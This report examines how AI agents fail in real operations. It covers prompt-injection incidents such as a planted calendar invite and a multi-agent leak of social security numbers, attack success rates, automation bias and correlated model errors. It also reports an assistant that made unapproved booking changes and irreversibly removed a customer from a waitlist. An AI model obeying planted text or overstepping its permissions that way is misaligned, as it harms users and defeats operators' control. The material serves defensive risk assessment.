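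The workflow can still pay a fraudster, since a false account number in the correct field may get past a careless check. But the supplier controls only a few values, and an engineer can list what each one can cause. The agent's next action depends partly on text the supplier writes, and the possible effects include everything the agent has permission to do. The organisation could reduce this added risk by giving the agent fewer permissions. If the agent could only fill in the workflow's fields and could not approve anything, a successful injection would achieve little more than a false invoice does today.

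### A calendar invitation that exposed private meetings

A flaw in Google's Gemini assistant worked in almost the same way. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) relays the account of Miggo, the security company that discovered the flaw.

The attacker sent the victim an ordinary calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. The instruction took effect only when the victim asked Gemini a harmless question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the day's entries, including the planted one. It then wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the victim a normal-looking reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

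The attacker was allowed to send an invitation and see some events, but not to read the private meetings. Gemini had the victim's access rights, and the attacker used them through Gemini. An older calendar program would have displayed the same description as text. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, concludes that vulnerabilities "now live in language, context, and AI behavior at runtime", as well as in code.

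In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes all four attacks to the same flaw. The security company Adversa AI reported a weakness in xAI's Grok in June 2026 and could still exploit it on 19 August, although its success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply over the summer. These accounts come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and they show that the attacks are possible but not how often anyone carries them out.

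### What developers have achieved

Developers have reported large improvements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts and could make 100 in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8 to 1.9 per cent.

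Training has also made the models themselves more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results published with the model, that this resistance improved more than anything else in its safety tests for agents. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

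OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack the company's other models so that OpenAI can find and fix their flaws before release. The company needed it partly because its latest models were already scoring at the top of the usual tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks, which matter more for an agent that reads outsiders' documents, succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time.

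*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack, because a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

### What independent tests have found

Human attackers are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants, 13 leading models and 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. The participants made 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent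 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even the lowest of those rates means one success in about 200 attempts, and the average participant made nearly 600. But most operators care about newer models, and the main test for those is one that Anthropic developed with the testing company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. According to the news aggregator TechFeed, the test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and its designers chose attacks that work in many settings.

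Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares how well different models resisted prompt injection, using results from July 2026. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The figure was 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9 per cent for Luna, another version of GPT-5.6.

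In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 per cent. These figures may not be comparable with those from July, because Gray Swan's list of changes refers to a version 2.0 of the test.

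Operators who want to keep their data on site may prefer an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own machines, but the tracker found such models generally easier to manipulate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A water utility that chose a local model to avoid sending plant data to a cloud provider could therefore end up with an agent that is far easier to manipulate.

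A model's measured resistance varies from test to test. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5 per cent in the public competition, 1.4 per cent in Anthropic's browser test with safeguards, and 4.7 per cent for the "very strong" attacks in another Gray Swan test. The ranking of models can also change. Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, but in the Gray Swan test an attacker was more than twice as likely to succeed against Luna as against Sol. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, claims the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with the tracker's 2.5 per cent.

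Operators also have trouble finding comparable figures on prompt injection before they buy. When VentureBeat compared the developers' documents in mid-2026, Anthropic gave results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### When an attacker can try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

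1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.047, this rises from 4.7 per cent for one attempt to 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. Real results rise more slowly:

| Model and test | One attempt | Measured with retries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7 per cent | 33.6 per cent after 10; 63 per cent after 100 | 38 per cent; 99 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8 per cent | 78.6 per cent after 200 | Almost 100 per cent |
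| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1 per cent | 20.0 per cent after 15 | 38 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2 per cent | 2.0 per cent after 15 | 3 per cent |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the second from VentureBeat.

The gap probably exists because attempts aren't independent. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose attacks always succeed in 5 of 100 scenarios and never succeed in the other 95. An attacker would then succeed in 5 per cent of scenarios, whether they made one attempt at each or 100. If every attempt instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of success in every scenario, 100 attempts at each would succeed at least once in almost all of them. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes.

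Some uses may be robust to attack. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without extra safeguards. The same model fared badly on the graphical interface, where safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1 per cent. An operator should therefore ask for results from the kind of task the agent will do, because an attacker will look for the weak spots and an average over many tasks doesn't show where they are.

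Retrying can also expose the attacker, since each failure may leave traces. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Evtimov's group similarly advises blocking a source after several suspicious inputs. But an attacker can often practise elsewhere, by subscribing to the same commercial assistant or downloading the same open-weight model. They can then try hundreds of versions of the attack in private and send the target only the one that works best.

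Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Suppose 500 utilities each use an agent with a 2 per cent chance of failing within 15 attempts. An attacker who sends 15 emails to each would succeed against about ten on average, at almost no cost. Utilities with identical setups may fail or resist together, so the actual number could be well above or below ten.

An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test Anthropic commissioned for a setting in its coding agent that replaces human approval with an automatic check. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that setting, and it succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of trials. The first test had measured resistance to a list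 of attacks that did not include his.

According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. An attack success rate of 2 per cent within 15 attempts may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a clerk to check, but it isn't for one that can shut off a town's water, unless something other than the model prevents the worst command from taking effect.

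### How a compromise spreads between agents

Many organisations connect several agents so that each can specialise. Often, an orchestrator divides the user's request into tasks, passes them to other agents and combines their answers. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested whether one piece of planted text could take over such a system even when the database enforced proper access rights.

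The system had an orchestrator, a database agent and an agent that sent emails. The database held a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. When answering a user without the right privileges, the database agent couldn't open the private table or even detect that it existed. An attacker with such an account therefore couldn't get the numbers by asking the system directly.

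The attacker instead put text in the public table. When a privileged user asked something harmless, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text along with the answer. The agent was acting with that user's rights, so the access control, working as designed, let it fetch the social security numbers. It passed them to the orchestrator with an instruction to send them on, and the orchestrator had the email agent send them to the attacker.

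The researchers tried ten attacks, each in two versions, against five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs per model. The figures below are the average number of ordinary user queries before the data leaked, across databases of three sizes:

| Model used for all three agents | Attacker knows the database's layout | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
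| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one database, no leak in the other two | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Keeping the layout secret helped only a little, and larger databases were no safer. Newer models would probably do much better, so the exact numbers are out of date. But even with a better model, the attacker writes the text only once, and the organisation's own staff repeat the attempt every time they ask a question that involves it.

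Naik and colleagues calculate that a model that leaks data in even 1 in 500 queries could leak the data of a 100-person company within five days, if each employee makes one such query a day. The chance of at least one leak in those 500 queries would be about 63 per cent. The rate is uncertain because o4-mini leaked the data only once in 500 runs in that setting, but the reasoning holds for any rate above zero.

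Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in this system when it ran all the agents, often because it recognised the planted text as suspicious. When the researchers kept it as the orchestrator but used GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, the data leaked after 6 to 16 queries on average. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the paraphrase no longer looked like an attack. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. An operator who uses a strong model as the orchestrator but cheaper models to read outside material may therefore get little protection from the strong one.

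A model that resists an attack in one system may still fail in another. In a simpler system without the email agent, the attacker's text contained an instruction to put the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data after an average of 78 queries with the smallest database and 450 to 500 with the larger ones. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had made it wary of suspicious email addresses in particular.

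The purchasing scenario has the same weakness. The other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, so a payment agent might accept "approved by procurement" without examining the supplier's document. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the general point that if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can affect A. A conventional payment program also relies on the approval program that feeds it, but it accepts only a few defined messages, such as an order number and a yes or no. Agents exchange free text, so any message can carry new instructions.

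Planted text can also keep affecting a model after the conversation in which the model read it. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a flaw that the security company Radware found in ChatGPT's connections to email and other services. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant save the instruction to its long-term memory, where it would affect later sessions, or send it to other people from the victim's mailbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 without explaining how.

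Worms have spread between conventional programs for decades, usually through a specific programming error that a patch can remove. A patch can also close one route between agents, but they still have to read each other's messages to do their work. There is much less research on these interactions than on attacks against single models. Xu and colleagues consider defences for individual models well established and the study of risks between agents still largely exploratory.

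## What changes when an AI takes over a human decision

An AI agent that approves supplier payments usually replaces a clerk. The clerk's written duties might fill half a page and cover the same checks as a fixed approval workflow. An agent built only from those duties will lack several protections that the clerk provided without being asked.

### Checks that nobody wrote down

Suppose an email arrives late on a Friday in which a regular supplier announces a new bank account and asks for an urgent advance. The clerk might do any of the following, and each can go wrong:

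| What the clerk might do | How it protects the organisation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the request is odd | This supplier normally phones, and has never wanted an advance before | After nine hours of invoices, she no longer notices |
| Ask a colleague | Someone with different experience looks at the request | The colleague is busy and trusts her judgement |
| Refuse | An attacker who controls the email account still can't make her sign | A caller posing as the finance director frightens her into it, or someone bribes her |
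| Leave it until Monday | The real supplier may report the fraud by then | Honest suppliers also wait for their money |
| Decide differently from the clerk at the next desk | A trick that works on one of them may fail on the other | Two honest suppliers get different treatment |
| Answer for the result | She could lose her job, so she has a reason to be careful | Fear of blame may lead her to hide a mistake |

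A model doesn't get tired or have debts that make a bribe tempting, and it can apply the same standard to the four-hundredth invoice of the day as to the first. But planted text can mislead it, much as a convincing phone call can mislead a clerk. Attackers can also practice on a commercial model before the real attack, which they can't do with the clerk. A clerk who was nearly fooled by a false invoice will probably remember it and warn the others, whereas a failed attack usually leaves a deployed model just as vulnerable until somebody notices the attempt and changes the system.

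Designers can rebuild some of these checks. Conventional software can hold every payment to a changed account for two days, and a model trained on past payments may spot unusual ones better than a tired clerk. But designers first have to know that the check existed. It won't be in the written procedure, so they need to look at the requests that staff questioned, delayed or refused.

### Robodebt

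Robodebt, the nickname for a scheme the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019, is one of the best-known cases of automated decisions replacing human review, though it involved no AI. The scheme was meant to recover welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The government's program divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

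Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The program would spread her earnings over the full tax year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and flag A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits. The department would then ask her to explain the mismatch. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her old payslips, she could end up with a debt she didn't owe.

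Officers had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, and they could ask an employer when somebody had worked. An officer who learned that a job had ended in December would have seen at once why the figures differed. The automated scheme handled about 20,000 mismatches a week. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

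Robodebt used conventional rules written by people, a division and a comparison. A government therefore doesn't need a trained model to remove the officer, make claimants prove their innocence and repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Human judgement also failed higher up. Officials went ahead with the averaging method although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it didn't fit the law, according to the Royal Commission that reported on the scheme in 2023.

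A trained model might have avoided Robodebt's mistake by reading the payslips and picking up the date on which the job ended. But Robodebt's rule was so simple that critics could expose the flaw with a single worked example. If a model had learned the same mistake, claimants might have had to collect hundreds of decisions to demonstrate it.

### Keeping a person as supervisor

The usual remedy is to have a person oversee the AI component's decisions or recommendations. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of plant equipment "without a human in the loop", and some laws require human oversight.

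In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", on conventional control systems in factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising automation is harder than it sounds. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails, which tends to happen in the most difficult situations.

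People are poorly suited to monitoring, since even a motivated observer can't pay effective attention for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and a current understanding of what the plant is doing, which someone who has only been watching may lack. Good automation can also hide a developing fault. If the pipe from a pump to a tank starts to leak, the controller will run the pump for longer, and the tank level will look normal until the pump can no longer keep up. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators so rarely intervene.

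Trained models are harder to supervise than written rules. An operator can check whether a pump did what a written rule required. With a trained model, she has no such standard and must judge for herself whether the pump should have stopped at 4.1 metres on a wet Sunday. That is difficult if she adopted the model because it makes such decisions better than she does.

### What professionals do with wrong advice

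Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated output when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

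| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any product works. That is more useful for a security assessment, because an attacker who has corrupted a model also chooses what it suggests. Without review, all of the false suggestions would have gone through. The very experienced radiologists stopped nearly half of them, and the inexperienced ones stopped about a fifth.

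Those radiologists saw a suggestion whether they wanted one or not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which participants could choose whether to consult the AI. All 44 were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources available. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

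Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the treatment group's cases contained inserted errors, so a wrong recommendation probably lowered scores by more than the average suggests. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

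The trial was small and used fictitious cases. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a separate simulation study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy to below its starting level.

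Newer models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, but that won't necessarily help the supervisor. The study used deliberately inserted errors, like those an attacker would introduce. Also, a doctor who has seen a model give 200 good answers may check the next one less carefully.

### Loss of skill

When a hospital or plant loses its AI component to a fault or an attack, it depends on people who can still do the work without it. CISA warns that plant staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. The best measurements of this effect so far come from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination.

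*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool arrived. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

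This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed, for example in the proportion of women, and although the researchers adjusted for several differences, others may remain. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they found. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so doctors may have found less because they were busier. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change.

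A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
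|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| 6 experienced | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for patient differences, their results without it were almost the same before and after they used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of skill might therefore be temporary.

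The Norwegian figures don't rule out a modest loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the size of the Polish one. The Polish study's design is also closer to a sudden outage at a plant, when staff who have been using AI have to work without it. Neither study covers the longer-term problem Bainbridge described, in which the people who learned the work by hand retire and are replaced by people who have only ever supervised automation.

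### When a person and a model do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

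On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The organisation would therefore have got better results on average by using only the stronger of the two.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies and found a similar pattern, with g = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers from all 420, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The second figure also uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments test the AI by itself.

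These averages conceal a large difference that matters when choosing a supervisor. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both parties when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81 per cent | 73 per cent | 90 per cent |
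| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent | 73 per cent | 69 per cent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it override the AI in the wrong cases. This is a problem for human oversight because organisations most want to give AI the decisions it makes better than their staff do.

A human supervisor can also stop some attacks, even if they make the system less accurate in ordinary use. In the hotel-review experiment, human involvement reduced the number of correct answers by four in every hundred, but nobody was attacking the model. If an attacker could make the model approve any review they liked, even a mediocre human checker would stop some of the fakes. That may not justify the lost accuracy for hotel reviews, but it could easily do so for payments or pump commands, where one bad decision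 can do more harm than many small mistakes.

Oversight also improves when supervisors get help deciding what to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light and averaged from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small.

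The supervisor also needs an independent way to check the AI's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research indicating that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to verify. CISA recommends training plant staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. An operator who can hear the pump drawing in air can tell something is wrong without relying on the model. If her screen shows only the tank reading the model received, a forged reading that causes a wrong output will also mislead her.

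Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better combined results. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the payments example, the AI component might read the invoices and fill in the fields, while the clerk handles every change of bank account herself.

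Explanations are a less certain remedy. They had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The medical education review reports that explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong recommendations. These findings may be compatible. If explanations make people follow the AI more often, their results will improve as long as the AI is usually right, but they will also be easier to mislead when an attacker has tampered with it.

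### Many offices, one model

Individual clerks make different mistakes, which limits how far any one mistake can spread. Suppose a criminal sends the same forged payslip to 200 benefits offices, and it fools one clerk in 20. About ten offices pay and 190 refuse, and some of those refusals will probably reach a fraud investigator. If all 200 offices use the same model with the same settings, the forgery will tend to succeed everywhere or nowhere. Once the criminal finds a version that works, there may be no refusals for an investigator to notice. Randomness in a language model's answers and local differences in its instructions weaken this effect but don't remove it.

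Honest claimants can also be harmed when two offices rely on the same model, because the second office will usually repeat the first one's wrongful rejection. If clerks each wrongly reject one valid claim in 20, independently of each other, two clerks would both reject only about one valid claim in 400.

Uniformity has advantages too. Claimants in different towns get the same treatment, a consistent error may show up more clearly in the statistics, and one correction can reach every office. Human decision-makers are not fully independent either, since they attend the same courses and follow the same manuals, and the mistake in Robodebt came from one policy.

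Buying from different suppliers may restore less variety than organisations hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choices.

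Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Company names also didn't reliably show which models would err alike. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

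Some shared errors are to be expected, because a question may have one tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this in a test of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured how much more often the pair failed together than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing models with dissimilar writing patterns may therefore roughly halve the excess, but differences in the meaning of their answers did not predict which pairs had less of it. An operator would see more matching errors than these figures suggest, because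 they leave out agreement attributed to tempting answers, which still does harm.

The effect on a group decision is easy to calculate. Suppose n advisers each estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ² and average out to zero, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the forecasts of several advisers reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models makes the typical error only about 8 per cent smaller than one model's, and averaging any number of similar models could reduce it by at most about 12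 per cent. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts reduces the typical error by 32 per cent. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, but the gap is large.

Voting has the same limitation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

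This also limits what an organisation gains by replacing the human supervisor with a second model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This problem affected the traffic lights in the trial with 72 doctors less, because the researchers had inserted the errors into one model's advice and the three rating models weren't especially likely to share them. A second model is therefore likely to be more useful against tampering with the first model's output than against a mistake that both have learned. It may also fail if it reads the same supplier's document as the first, since the planted sentence can then influence both.

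## How unexpected behaviour turns into real damage

A wrong output causes harm only when someone or something acts on it. Whether the error comes from a planted sentence, a poisoned archive or an ordinary mistake by the model, the damage depends on how much authority the component has, how fast it acts, how tightly other parts of the operation depend on it, how soon somebody notices, and whether anybody can undo the action.

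Suppose the pump model wrongly leaves the pump off one Monday morning, and the procurement agent wrongly pays an invoice into a false account:

| | Pump left off | Payment to a false account |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The model's output goes straight to the motor | The agent can approve payments by itself |
| Speed | The tank drains over six hours | The money leaves within seconds |
| Dependence | The hospital and the fire hydrants draw on the same tank | The accounts program marks the invoice as paid, so nobody looks at it again |
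| Detection | A low-level alarm, if it has its own sensor | The real supplier complains, perhaps a month later |
| Undoing it | Restarting the pump refills the tank, unless the pipes have already lost pressure and let in dirty water | The bank may recover the money if someone asks before the criminal moves it |

The pump error is less dangerous than it sounds because the water in the tank gives the operator six hours to correct it. The payment, however, is complete before anyone can look at it. The comparison could reverse if the town had no storage tank and the pump fed the pipes directly, because the taps would then run dry within minutes.

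A component's authority includes the permissions that people meant to grant it, plus any access key it can find and any weakness it can exploit in a connected system. Such keys and weaknesses both played a part in incidents in 2026.

### Counting wrong acts before anyone notices

For a component that makes many similar decisions, a simple formula estimates how many will go wrong before someone steps in:

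wrong acts before detection = rate × error probability × detection delay

If an office needs two hours to notice a problem, an AI component that makes 600 decisions an hour and gets 0.2 per cent of them wrong will make an average of 600 × 0.002 × 2 = 2.4 mistakes in that time. A person who makes 10 decisions an hour and gets 1 per cent wrong will make an average of 10 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.2. The person is five times as likely to get any one decision wrong, but the AI component makes twelve times as many mistakes because it works 60 times as fast. To bring the AI component's average down to 0.2, the office would have to notice the problem within 10 minutes.

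This comparison makes the person look better because they do only a sixtieth of the work. Sixty people could handle all 600 cases an hour, but would make 12 wrong decisions in the same two hours. An office that has to decide 600 cases an hour anyway is therefore better off with the AI component. The speed becomes a danger when an organisation uses it to make decisions it would never have had the staff for, as the Australian government did with Robodebt. But the formula also leaves out the benefits of speed, such as a claimant getting her money today instead of in six weeks.

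Error counts also leave out severity. A misspelt name and a missed cancer each count as one error, so a component with few errors can still do more harm than one with many.

The formula gives an average, which can hide errors that arrive together. Suppose the model makes no mistakes for 499 hours and then gets every decision wrong in the next hour because a large supplier has changed the layout of its invoices. Its long-run error rate is still 0.2 per cent, but it makes 600 wrong decisions in that hour. Sixty clerks would be unlikely to all make mistakes at once unless they were following the same bad instruction. But a burst of errors is easier to notice than one error in every 500 decisions, so the detection delay may be shorter.

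Finally, the formula is of little use when a single act does all the damage, since noticing the act sooner won't prevent the harm. Only tighter limits on the component's authority, or a way to reverse the act, will help.

### Wrong outputs without an attacker

Sometimes the people who set a component's goal leave out something they care about. If the pump model's training score rewards low electricity use and penalises only overflows, the highest-scoring strategy is to leave the pump off.

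The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case that ABC News reported in August 2026. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The harm was small, but similar behaviour in a hospital's waiting list system could delay a patient's treatment.

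An AI agent may find a shortcut to a badly chosen goal that nobody listed in advance. A written rule can also have a badly chosen goal, but it works the same way every time, and an engineer can read it.

A component can also fail because conditions have changed since its training. If a brewery opens in the town and doubles the demand for water on Mondays, the model may keep stopping the pump at levels that used to be safe. The written rule works better here because it restarts the pump at 3 metres whatever the demand. A pump on a simple timer would fail in the same way as the model.

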